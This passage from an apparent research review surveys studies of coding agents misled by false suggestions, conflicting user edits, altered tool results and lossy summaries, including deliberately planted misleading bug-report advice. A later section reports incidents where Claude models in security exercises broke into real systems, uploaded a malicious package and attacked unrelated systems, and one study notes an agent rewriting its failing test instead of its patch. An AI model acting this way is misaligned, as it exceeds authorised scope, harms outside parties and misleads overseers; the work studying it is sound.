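The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The same model in the same agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent but 5.2 in OpenCode. The researchers call this a jagged frontier because no model was the most robust in every setting.

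Three of the 26 tasks from SWE-bench Pro accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point average loss, or nearly 40 points each. Some of that concentration is probably luck, since 20 runs per condition leave wide uncertainty about any one task. The rewrites also made successful runs more expensive in most combinations, by up to 23% on SWE-bench Verified.

The experiment did not test each rewrite separately. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) uses newer models to compare groups of rewrites, but measures only whether an agent can locate a fault without using tools. The rewrites lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna 6 and 0.9 for Qwen 3.8, and did not lower it for Sol 6.1. Renaming variables and adding dead code changed accuracy by at most one point. Restructured loops and double negations did more harm, costing both Qwen 3.8 and Luna 6 between 2.1 and 3.8 points. These two models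 apparently treated unusual code as faulty, since in about 70% of their new errors they placed the fault in a condition with a double negation, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines.

Something similar happened in a full repair run, with worse consequences. The model Kimi K2.5 had written an incorrect fix for the testing tool pytest, and a test failed. One of the rewrites had split a text string in the code under test in two. Kimi blamed the failure on the split string rather than its own edit, and submitted the wrong fix. The rewrite had not broken anything, and the failed test should have alerted Kimi to its error.

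Other agents noticed the rewrites. MiniMax M2.5 once looked through the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and reverted that commit before finishing. An agent can't do this with a developer's real code, because its oddities have usually accumulated over years.

### Repeating the same misreading

Running an agent several times would expose many of its wrong assumptions if it made them at random, but an agent can fail the same task on every run. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) reports 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first 1,000, four models attempted each task five times with the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests, and on 19 tasks all five of its fixes failed. All five fixes also failed on 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1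 Pro, which more often ended a run without submitting anything.

GPT-5 failed all five attempts on 19 tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of failing, that would happen on about three. Much of the gap could arise because some tasks are harder than others. The fixes themselves are better evidence of a repeated misreading. In one task, the library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table, and the correct repair was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning about a future change, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps, and all five of its fixes failed too.

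Mehta also found that the text of five failed fixes for one task was far more similar than the text of fixes for different tasks. This is a weak test, because any two fixes for the same bug are likely to touch the same code. A closer comparison used tasks where an agent submitted a fix only some of the time and never succeeded. The repeated failures were more similar to each other than the fixes for those tasks were. GPT-5 had no such tasks, so this comparison does not cover it.

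Some of these failures may not be misreadings, because the eight tasks that no model solved may include some of the faulty ones that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Outcomes also varied more from run to run than Mehta suggests in describing almost every task as solved in all five runs or in none. GPT-5 solved 31 tasks at least once, but succeeded in only about 72% of its runs on those tasks.

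Even so, consistency across runs is not evidence that a fix is correct. All five runs use the same model and the same request, so a phrase that causes a wrong fix in one run can cause it in the others. Across the four models, greater similarity between fixes did not go with a higher resolve rate. Claude had the highest resolve rate, 65%, and the least similar fixes.

The remaining 750 runs tested whether a prompt before the first edit could prevent the misreadings. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug left Claude at 65% and raised GPT-5 only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left it at 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five failed submissions fell from 19 to 16. Both prompts rely on the agent's own reading of the issue, which may already be wrong.

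## Wrong suggestions that become the agent's plan

Issues often include the reporter's theory of what causes the bug. A correct theory helps the agent considerably. In experiments from 2026, a wrong theory lowered the scores of five strong models on SWE-bench Verified by between 7 and 17 percentage points, although the models could read and run the code to check the theory.

### How a suggestion steers each stage

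A suggestion first affects where the agent looks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, read the records of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three repair tools had failed. In one task, a report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposed adding an argument to the function that wraps results in a table. The tool worked on that output code, but the fault came earlier, where two other files converted the input to plain arrays too soon. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so these cases are better evidence of how suggestions mislead agents than of how often they do.

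The search then limits what the agent reads. An issue about the "verbose" option of the code checker pylint led a tool to search for that word. The tool edited a file that describes the option, but the bug was in three other files that process command-line arguments. Another issue used Django's class `MultiValueField` as its example, and the tool patched that class without opening `boundfield.py`, where the fix belonged. An issue can mislead the search this way without proposing a wrong cause. An agent that never opens the right file also misses the evidence against its theory. In the hotel example, `invoice.py` multiplies nights by price, which looks normal whichever user is right.

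An agent can find the right file and still base its edit on a wrong diagnosis. For MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues examined a real issue with scikit-learn's `f1_score` function. A user had asked the function to average over selected labels, but it averaged over all of them. The user wrote that this happened whenever the selection included label 0, but the function ignored the selection every time. The agent found the averaging code and added a special case for selections that include label 0.

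The same diagnosis then determines what the agent tests. Liu and colleagues describe a report about the algebra library SymPy whose suggested change fixed the expression in the report, `Mod(3*i, 2)`, but broke others, so a test of that one expression would pass. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes another SymPy task, in which an agent reproduced a wrong result, misjudged the cause and wrote a patch. The patch gave the expected output on the agent's own test cases but failed the project's test of a different method.

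*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar pattern "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to judge other people's patches, and some of these programs rejected valid solutions for not meeting a condition that the task did not require. In eight of 16 such cases, the agent had tested its program only on solutions that met the condition, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

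A test is commonly considered good if it fails on the original code and passes on the developers' fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) notes that even such a test can cover only one form of the bug and lead the agent to a partial patch. The invoice test in the hotel example meets this standard, even though the agent had edited the wrong file. When a test fails on the agent's patch, the agent can also change the test instead of the patch. In one Django task from the study by Liu and colleagues, the tool rewrote its failing test script and argued that the new version would better match real use.

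### Full and partial adoption

MIRAGE-Bench isolates the step at which an agent accepts or rejects a false diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least three of five models had solved, so that difficulty alone was unlikely to explain a mistake. For each task, o4-mini read the correct patch and wrote two or three professional-sounding sentences that blamed something near the real cause. The researchers added this text to the issue and ran SWE-agent with GPT-4.1. They cut each run where the agent had gathered the relevant information and was about to act. Each tested model then produced the next step from that record, and o4-mini scored it.

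Agents that fully adopted the false diagnosis repeated it in their reasoning and began making edits based on it. In a pylint task, an agent that partially adopted the diagnosis searched for a function it had implicated, but neither endorsed nor questioned the claim. An agent that resisted the diagnosis, in a task on the astronomy library Astropy, read the code identified as the cause, saw that it could not produce the reported behavior, and went to look at how the object was created.

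Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fully misled in 20% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34%, GPT-4o in 35% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 49%. Claude's average score implies that it was partly influenced in another 38% and resisted in about 41%.

These rates measure a single step by models from 2024 and 2025, not the outcome of a run. An agent that starts a wrong edit may still undo it, and one that investigates a suspect function, as in the pylint case, may be doing what a careful programmer would. The scoring rules also counted an empty response as misled. o4-mini agreed with human judges about 76% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark.

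### Measuring the cost of bad advice

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how a false suggestion affects the outcome of an agent's run. The name refers to the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution X instead of the actual problem Y. The researchers added a false suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks and left the files and tests unchanged.

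For the two SWE-bench benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions. It received the issue, the correct patch and the tests the patch had to pass, and it could explore the repository. It was instructed to propose a wrong file, change or cause, so that an agent following the advice would still fail at least some tests. Each suggestion began with "I think" and avoided words such as "maybe". One suggestion for a Django bug was to strip line breaks from usernames in the login forms, on the grounds that the validators were "working as designed".

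Many issues already contained advice from the person who reported the bug, which could have contradicted the false suggestion. The researchers therefore used Gemini 3.1 Pro to separate the factual description in each issue from this advice (any proposed fix, guess at the cause or pointer to code), and replaced the advice with the false suggestion. On Terminal-Bench, they added one or two sentences to the instructions. The models did not all receive the same suggestions there, because each Gemini model received its own, while Claude and GPT received ones written by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

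The main measure is the relative drop, which is the fall in score divided by the original score. With the false suggestion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 77.2% to 68.8%, a loss of 8.4 percentage points and a relative drop of 10.9%. The table gives the scores without and with the false suggestion, then the relative change.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
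|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 (−10.9%) | 53.8 → 37.2 (−30.8%) | 67.4 → 36.0 (−46.7%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 (−9.2%) | 53.8 → 42.8 (−20.3%) | 68.5 → 44.9 (−34.4%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 (−10.5%) | 61.5 → 63.0 (+2.4%) | 67.4 → 53.9 (−20.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 (−16.1%) | 71.0 → 59.5 (−16.2%) | 67.9 → 61.7 (−9.1%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 (−20.5%) | 57.5 → 48.0 (−16.5%) | 76.5 → 58.0 (−24.2%) |

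All three companies have released newer models since. None of these five models was the most resistant on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell the least on Terminal-Bench, but it fell more than any Gemini model's on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus also started with the highest score.

The one gain, 1.5 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro, is probably noise, since it amounts to three of the 200 tasks attempted. Bjarnason and colleagues found that totals can vary more than that between identical runs. Small differences between models also mean little, because Claude and GPT attempted only 200 tasks from each SWE-bench benchmark and Terminal-Bench has just 89. The overall decline is much clearer, since 14 of the 15 scores fell, most by more than seven points.

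The average relative drop in score was 13% on SWE-bench Verified, where original scores were highest, 16% on SWE-bench Pro and 27% on Terminal-Bench. These results do not fit the pattern Wu and colleagues report, in which models seemed more susceptible on easier benchmarks.

### What caused the drop

Each task kept the same repository and tests in both conditions, so apart from chance, the average drop must come from the altered request. But the SWE-bench requests both gained false advice and lost any true advice in the original issue. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 298 contained some advice.

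A further test with two models suggests that the false advice caused most of the drop in scores. When Wu and colleagues added the false advice to the original issue and kept the user's own direction, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.8%, the same as when the false advice replaced that direction. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72.4%, compared with 70.8% when the direction was replaced. Splitting the issue and putting it back together with its original advice lowered scores by less than one point.

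*XYEval* doesn't test harmless suggestions of similar length, but another experiment gives some idea of what extra text does. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) compared what a program does in passing and failing tests and added a short account of the differences to each issue. Over five repair agents, this correct diagnosis raised the resolve rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 48.5% to 70.9%, while a diagnosis from a different issue left it about the same. Extra diagnostic text therefore seems harmless when it is unrelated to the bug. A false suggestion probably needs to be plausible to mislead, and those in *XYEval* were plausible because their author had seen the code and the answer. An ordinary user couldn't expect to produce as large a gain as the correct diagnoses did, because the researchers derived them from the benchmark's own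 tests.

The drops in *XYEval* thus estimate the effect of skillfully chosen bad advice. A user's honest mistake may be easier to detect or happen to be harmless, but someone writing a hostile bug report could choose the advice just as carefully.

### Warning the agent

Wu and colleagues tested two warnings in the agent's standing instructions. The general warning described the XY problem and told the agent to evaluate all user suggestions critically. The specific warning quoted the false suggestion, called it a deliberate distractor, and told the agent to ignore it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

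| Benchmark and model | Original request | False suggestion | With general warning | With specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 | 36.0 | 55.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 | 44.9 | 57.3 | 66.3 |
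| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 | 53.9 | 68.5 | 70.6 |

The general warning recovered more than half of the loss on Terminal-Bench but little or none of it on SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues suggest that general warnings fail on complex tasks with many turns, but Terminal-Bench tasks also take many turns, so this can't be the whole explanation. The placement of the wrong suggestion may also matter. On Terminal-Bench it came as an opinion at the end of the instructions, whereas a guess at the cause is a normal part of a bug report.

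The specific warning restored the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to almost their original levels or slightly above. This suggests that the models had failed tasks because they trusted the suggestion. The warning is not a practical defense, because whoever writes it must already know which advice is wrong. It also gives the agent a hint by ruling out one explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, models did better with the false suggestion and the specific warning than with the question alone.

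The figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Verified are doubtful. The paper's tables list them, but according to its appendix, the researchers did not test this model with warnings on that benchmark.

### Correction under orders to comply

The researchers also tried the opposite instruction, telling agents that they must follow the user's suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about two thirds of what it solved with the original issues. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%, more than three quarters of what it solved with the original issues. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to run code, see that the suggested fix did not work and correct it.

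This is good evidence that following bad advice at the start need not ruin a run, but it does not show that testing rescued every one of these runs. Some of the advice may have been compatible with a correct fix, because the model that wrote the suggestions was told to give its best attempt if it could not find one that would make the tests fail. An agent could also have made the suggested change and then fixed the real cause, or ignored the suggestion from the start.

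### What agents did with the advice

The false suggestions hardly changed the average number of turns per task, so the loss did not come from agents giving up early or searching for much longer. Someone monitoring only the length of a run would therefore probably not notice that the agent had accepted a false premise.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to mark where agents explicitly agreed or disagreed with the advice. Almost all the agreement occurred in failed runs, where agents usually agreed early on. Disagreement occurred mostly in successful runs. Some of those agents rejected the suggestion immediately, while others came to disagree gradually as the results of their commands contradicted it.

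When agents agreed with a wrong suggestion, they usually accepted it as fact without visible scrutiny, in 54% to 89% of cases depending on the model. One agent wrote that the description "correctly points out" the source of the problem, although the claim was false. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead let the user's suggestion override other constraints in 24% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 expressed doubt but complied anyway in 19%. GPT 5.5 rarely did either.

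Agents also restated the user's suggestion as their own idea. In one task involving the data library xarray, the user suggested changing the `stack` method in a particular file. The agent later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". On SWE-bench Verified, both models tested made such first-person claims more than twice as often when given the suggestion as in runs on the same tasks without it. The runs without it account for cases where an agent reaches the same wrong idea on its own. Once the agent has restated the suggestion, its context contains the claim twice, and the second copy isn't attributed to the user.

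The link between agreement and failure does not by itself show that agreement causes failure. On a hard task, an agent may be unable to either spot the flaw in the advice or fix the bug. Success can also lead to disagreement, because an agent that has found the real cause has a reason to reject the false one. The experiments that changed the agents' behavior are stronger evidence of causation. Ordering Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply lowered its score from 68.8% to 50.2%, while the specific warning nearly eliminated agreement and raised the score to 78.2%. Following the advice does cause failures, but comparing successful and failed runs cannot show how many.

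### Why drops on solved tasks look larger

Wu and colleagues also report a drop calculated only from the tasks that a model solved with the original request. They argue that this isolates the effect of bad advice, because a task that the model failed anyway cannot show harm. But this selection introduces its own bias, because some of the original successes were lucky, and the model would fail some of those tasks on a second attempt even with an unchanged request.

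Suppose an agent solves each task half the time. If it is retested only on tasks it solved before, a suggestion with no effect would appear to cause a 50% drop. Testing it on all tasks would avoid this, because new successes would make up for the lost ones.

For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash originally solved 123 of 200 tasks on SWE-bench Pro. With the false suggestion, it failed eight of those but solved eleven others. Its score therefore rose by 2.4% over all tasks but fell by 6.5% on the tasks it had originally solved, a measure that excludes the eleven gains.

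With the wrong suggestion added, GPT 5.5 failed 46 of the 161 SWE-bench Verified tasks it had solved with the original request (28.6%). It also solved 13 tasks it had previously failed, so the total number solved fell by 20.5%. If the suggestion had no effect, losses and gains should have been about equal, so the gap is strong evidence of harm. However, some of the 46 losses would have happened anyway, and running the original request a second time would show how many.

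### A false statement about the surroundings

A false premise can also come from the people who set up a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models worked in the same kind of loop as agents on repair tasks, with runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

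In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials that gave it internet access, then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, it described its surroundings as a simulation. It noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but explained this away in the next step.

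Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

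Part of this gap could exist because the separate copies had to answer the question and the original model did not. But Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though the evidence had grown.

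Changing what the model wrote about its surroundings did not reliably change what it did. Anthropic restored the run just before the model committed to the upload, edited the preceding result to look more like the real internet, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the upload about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated route instead in 22% of continuations.

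A reminder of the task's scope also worked better when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last item in the context, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The drop might have occurred because the reminder was further back in the context, or because the actions that followed it had ignored it.

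These experiments start partway through the run, so they do not show how much the original false statement contributed. The model also had a strong reason to continue, since it could not finish its task otherwise. Another case suggests that this reason mattered. An internal research model went on to attack unrelated systems after the exercise shut down its target machine. When Anthropic added an option to end the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

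The research model tested whether its internet connection was real but misjudged the results. It counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone counted 66%. The model eventually recognized the name of a real company and stopped, but only 5.5% of continuations from the same point backed off within ten actions.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it over the network. Adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

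Anthropic first described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to coding runs. An agent's stated diagnosis is useful evidence of what misled it, but only changing the premise and running the agent again can show whether the premise determined its actions.

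## Changes to code, tool results and memory during a run

A wrong suggestion in a bug report is there from the start, and the agent can choose not to act on it. A change partway through a run is harder to handle because the agent has already read the code and formed a plan. Suppose the agent in the hotel example has read `count_nights` and intends to make it compare calendar dates. The user then edits the function to round down instead of up. The function now counts two nights for the October stay, but a guest who arrives at 3 pm and leaves at 10 am two days later, after 43 hours, pays for only one.

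When a function changes during a run, the agent's context still contains the old version. To finish the task, the agent has to notice the change, check whether the new code conflicts with the request, and test again, because its earlier tests ran on the old code. A false tool result or a faulty summary of earlier steps can also mislead the agent about what is in the repository, even if no file has changed.

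### How SWE-Touch builds a conflicting edit

Users often change code while an agent is working on it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59% of the recorded sessions in SWE-chat. The paper's benchmark, SWE-Touch, tests a deliberately difficult case in which the user's edit looks reasonable but conflicts with the task.

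For each task, the researchers ran three models and looked for lines that all the runs had edited or, failing that, read. A separate agent based on GPT 5.5 then made a small edit in or near those lines. It had access to the issue, the correct fix and the tests. The researchers told it to make the kind of mistake a confident developer might make, without syntax errors or obvious sabotage. The edits changed seven lines on average, compared with 13 for the correct fixes.

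The researchers checked that the edit alone did not solve the task, that the correct fix alone did, and that the two together failed the tests. Of the 192 edits they used, 150 passed all three checks. The other 42 changed the file so much that the correct fix could no longer be applied automatically, but the researchers kept them because the agent never receives that fix. They found no usable edit for another eight tasks, and in those the agent got only messages.

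The scaffold applied the edit when the agent first read or changed the relevant lines. It also sent the agent a message written by GPT-4o in the role of a user who believed the edit was correct. When the agent returned to those lines, the scaffold tried to apply the same edit again, up to three times in total. The messages became more insistent each time, and in the third the user told the agent to stop reverting or rewriting their code.

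### What the edits did to the resolve rate

Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times with the edits and three times without. The average resolve rate was 7.7 percentage points lower with the edits.

| Model | Without edits | With edits | Change in points | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | +6.4 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | −1.9 |
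| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | +2.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | +4.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | +9.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | +2.0 |

Every model did worse, but a model's original score poorly predicted how much it would lose. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max started about one point apart and ended almost eight points apart. The two best models lost so little that the drop could be ordinary variation between runs. Claude also encountered fewer edits than the others, because it often undid the first one and rewrote the surrounding lines, which prevented the scaffold from applying the edit again.

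The edits behind these figures came from an agent that knew the correct fix and chose changes that would interfere with it, so the figures don't estimate the harm of a typical user's edit. *XYEval* produced its false suggestions in much the same way.

To test whether any interruption makes an agent do worse, whatever the edit contains, the researchers gave seven of the models small edits that moved toward the correct fix but weren't enough to solve the task. The models' average resolve rate fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points with the conflicting edits. The comparison isn't exact, because the helpful edit came only once, after the agent had already changed the relevant lines, while the conflicting one could come three times and start earlier.

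Another test separated the effect of the edit from that of the message. Four models attempted the 200 tasks once in each condition, and the table shows the change in resolve rate in percentage points.

| What the agent received | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only, up to three | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Edits only, up to three | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 | −4.3 |
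| Both, once | −3.0 | +1.5 | −12.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Both, up to three times | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 | −4.6 |
| Both, up to five times | −3.5 | −1.5 | −16.5 | −5.0 | −6.6 |

The messages alone did no measurable harm, so the agents were not simply giving in to an insistent user. The edits did about as much harm without messages as with them, so telling an agent that the code had changed didn't help it much, although the message also claimed that the change was correct.

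### Why the agents failed

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the edits but had solved it without them. GPT 5.5 classified each run twice, and a third call settled the 6% of cases where the two main labels differed. In 63.3% of the runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had repaired only part of the affected behavior. Another 5.5% failed because of code elsewhere.

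In the hotel example, an agent that keeps the bad code leaves `count_nights` rounding down. An agent that replaces it wrongly might restore the division by 24 and add a special rule for October. An agent that repairs it incompletely might correct `count_nights` but leave a second function that still depends on the old rounding.

An agent can find the original bug and still keep bad code that stops its fix from working. In one Django task, a function that renamed records saved them to the default database instead of the intended one. GLM 5.1 correctly added the intended database to the save command. But the user's edit, a few lines above, made the function return early for every database except the default, so the corrected command could not run in the case the issue described. GLM looked at the file again, concluded that "the change has been made", and moved on to testing.

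For both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than 70% of failures involved keeping the user's code. Only 17.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures did, while 37.9% involved wrong replacements. Models that challenged the edit more often generally lost less, but with only nine models, this correlation could also reflect a general difference in ability.

As in *XYEval*, some of these losses were probably due to chance. Judged by the majority outcome of three runs, 215 combinations of model and task went from solved to unsolved when the edits were added, but 71 went from unsolved to solved.

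### Why extra work did not ensure recovery

Seven of the nine models took more steps with the edits, but extra steps did not reliably reduce the loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro took 4.7 more steps on average and lost 11 points, while GPT 5.5 took fewer steps than it did without the edits and had the smallest loss.

The researchers also studied 90 runs that received all three edits. In 64 of them, the agent removed the last edit, replaced it or otherwise worked against it, but 18 of those runs still failed. Among these 64 runs, the agent ran a median of one test after the edit in both the successful and the failed runs. An additional test helps only if it exercises the behavior that the edit changed and the agent knows the correct result.

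In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to fix a crash in Django's form code. The user's edit added a delete button to an empty form that should not have had one. Claude suspected that the user's messages were an attack, ignored them and wrote the correct fix. But it never removed the edit, so the finished file contained the fix followed by three copies of the user's code, which still affected the program. Claude's own test showed the delete button, and Claude took this as the intended behavior.

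An agent can also stop too soon. Kimi K2.6 solved an Astropy task in 53 tool calls without interference. When it received messages saying the function was already fixed, it made 13 calls, edited nothing and failed the task.

### Longer tasks and repeated edits

The researchers repeated the experiment on 25 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 25 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, running each condition twice. This time the scaffold delivered three different edits, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the number of steps the model had needed without interference. Models lost an average of 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE average understates the difficulty because five of the nine models solved fewer than 5% of its tasks even without edits, so their scores could not fall much. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE but none on SWE-bench Pro.

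More edits did not always do more harm. On SWE-bench Pro, the average loss grew from 3.9 points with one edit to 6.7 with five. On DeepSWE, the loss leveled off after three edits, and the two strongest models lost about half as much with three edits as with one. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated edits may help capable models find the code that matters. The pattern could also be due to chance, given 25 tasks, two runs and different edits in each condition.

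The main experiment doesn't measure the effect of a single early error, because the scaffold put the same error back after an agent had removed it. An agent that recovered at once could still fail later. The runs with one delivery come closer to measuring that effect. Their average loss of 4.0 points is almost as large as the 4.6 points with three deliveries, which suggests that the first edit caused most of the loss. But each figure comes from one run per task, and MiniMax M2.7 accounts for most of the average. The researchers also didn't deliver the same single edit early in some runs and late in others, so these results don't show whether timing mattered.

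### One wrong argument in a tool call

Unlike a conflicting edit, which stays in the repository where the agent can find it, a mistaken tool call may leave only a believable answer to the wrong question. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) introduced one such error in each run and compared the run with a clean run of the same model on the same task. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the experiment changed one important argument to another valid value, such as from London to Manchester, and returned the result of the altered call. The agent could notice the mismatch and call the tool again, but it couldn't prevent the first mistake.

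Across 1,085 pairs of runs, 52.4% of the clean runs and 74.5% of the altered runs gave wrong results. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. The tasks used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, so none involved repairing code. The seven models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, are also old.

The average includes many runs in which the altered call never ran. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often invented the result instead, so the change could hardly make its results worse. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none was invalid, errors rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This figure is less reliable than the average as a causal estimate because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the change.

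Agents could still recover. The clean run succeeded in 277 of those 376 pairs, and in about a third of those 277, the altered run did too. An altered run counted as a success only if the agent also made a call with the right argument. Altered runs failed most often because the agent never repeated the call correctly. In a repository, the equivalent would be an agent searching the wrong folder and accepting the empty list as proof that nothing else uses a function.

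The size of the effect depended heavily on how Gurram scored the answers. The main measure compared each run with the correct calls and values. When three language models instead graded the same answers against vague task descriptions, the increase was only 2.5 points, mainly because they marked most answers wrong in both the clean and altered runs.

### False results from a working tool

Tools can also return false results when an agent calls them correctly. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools and measured how often 14 models repeated the false content in their final answers.

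| Tool | Task | False content used | Used although the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second language model | Summaries of papers and novels | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. Only the code executor runs code, and its 300 problems were single calculations such as a logarithm or a division. None of the tasks required changing a program. Results for the code executor ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

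In the main test with code, the experiment multiplied every number in the output by a factor between one half and two, and sometimes reversed its sign, so running the calculation again didn't produce the correct number. A coding agent often has better ways to check, such as opening a file listed in a search result. But if a test environment is missing a package, tests can fail the same way every time, and repeating them won't reveal the cause.

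Many models detected that something was wrong. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they then used a false calculation result, and in most of those runs their reasoning contained the correct value. Across web search and code, only 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning to the user.

Six models used the false result of a calculation in 40.2% of runs when it came from a tool, but in only 1.8% when the same output came from the user. The models' access to tools and the exchange leading up to the answer also differed between the two cases, so the source may not explain the whole gap. Still, the models' use of the tool's false result is unlikely to come from a general inability to judge false numbers.

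An agent may also see evidence against an error too late. In the retail and airline tasks of *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), there were 44 runs in which agents relied on a planted error and eventually saw evidence against it. In 27 of those runs, they saw the evidence only after first using the affected information.

### What a summary can lose

A run can go wrong even when every file and tool result is correct, because the agent doesn't keep all of them in its context. Codex and Claude Code replace a long history with a summary, a process called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each later summary in these agents builds on the previous one. A fact that one summary leaves out is missing from the next unless the agent finds it again.

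The model that writes the summary has to choose what to keep before it knows what the agent will need. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records coin tosses. If the summary has a fixed maximum length, it must eventually leave out some results, and the agent won't be able to answer a later question about one of them.

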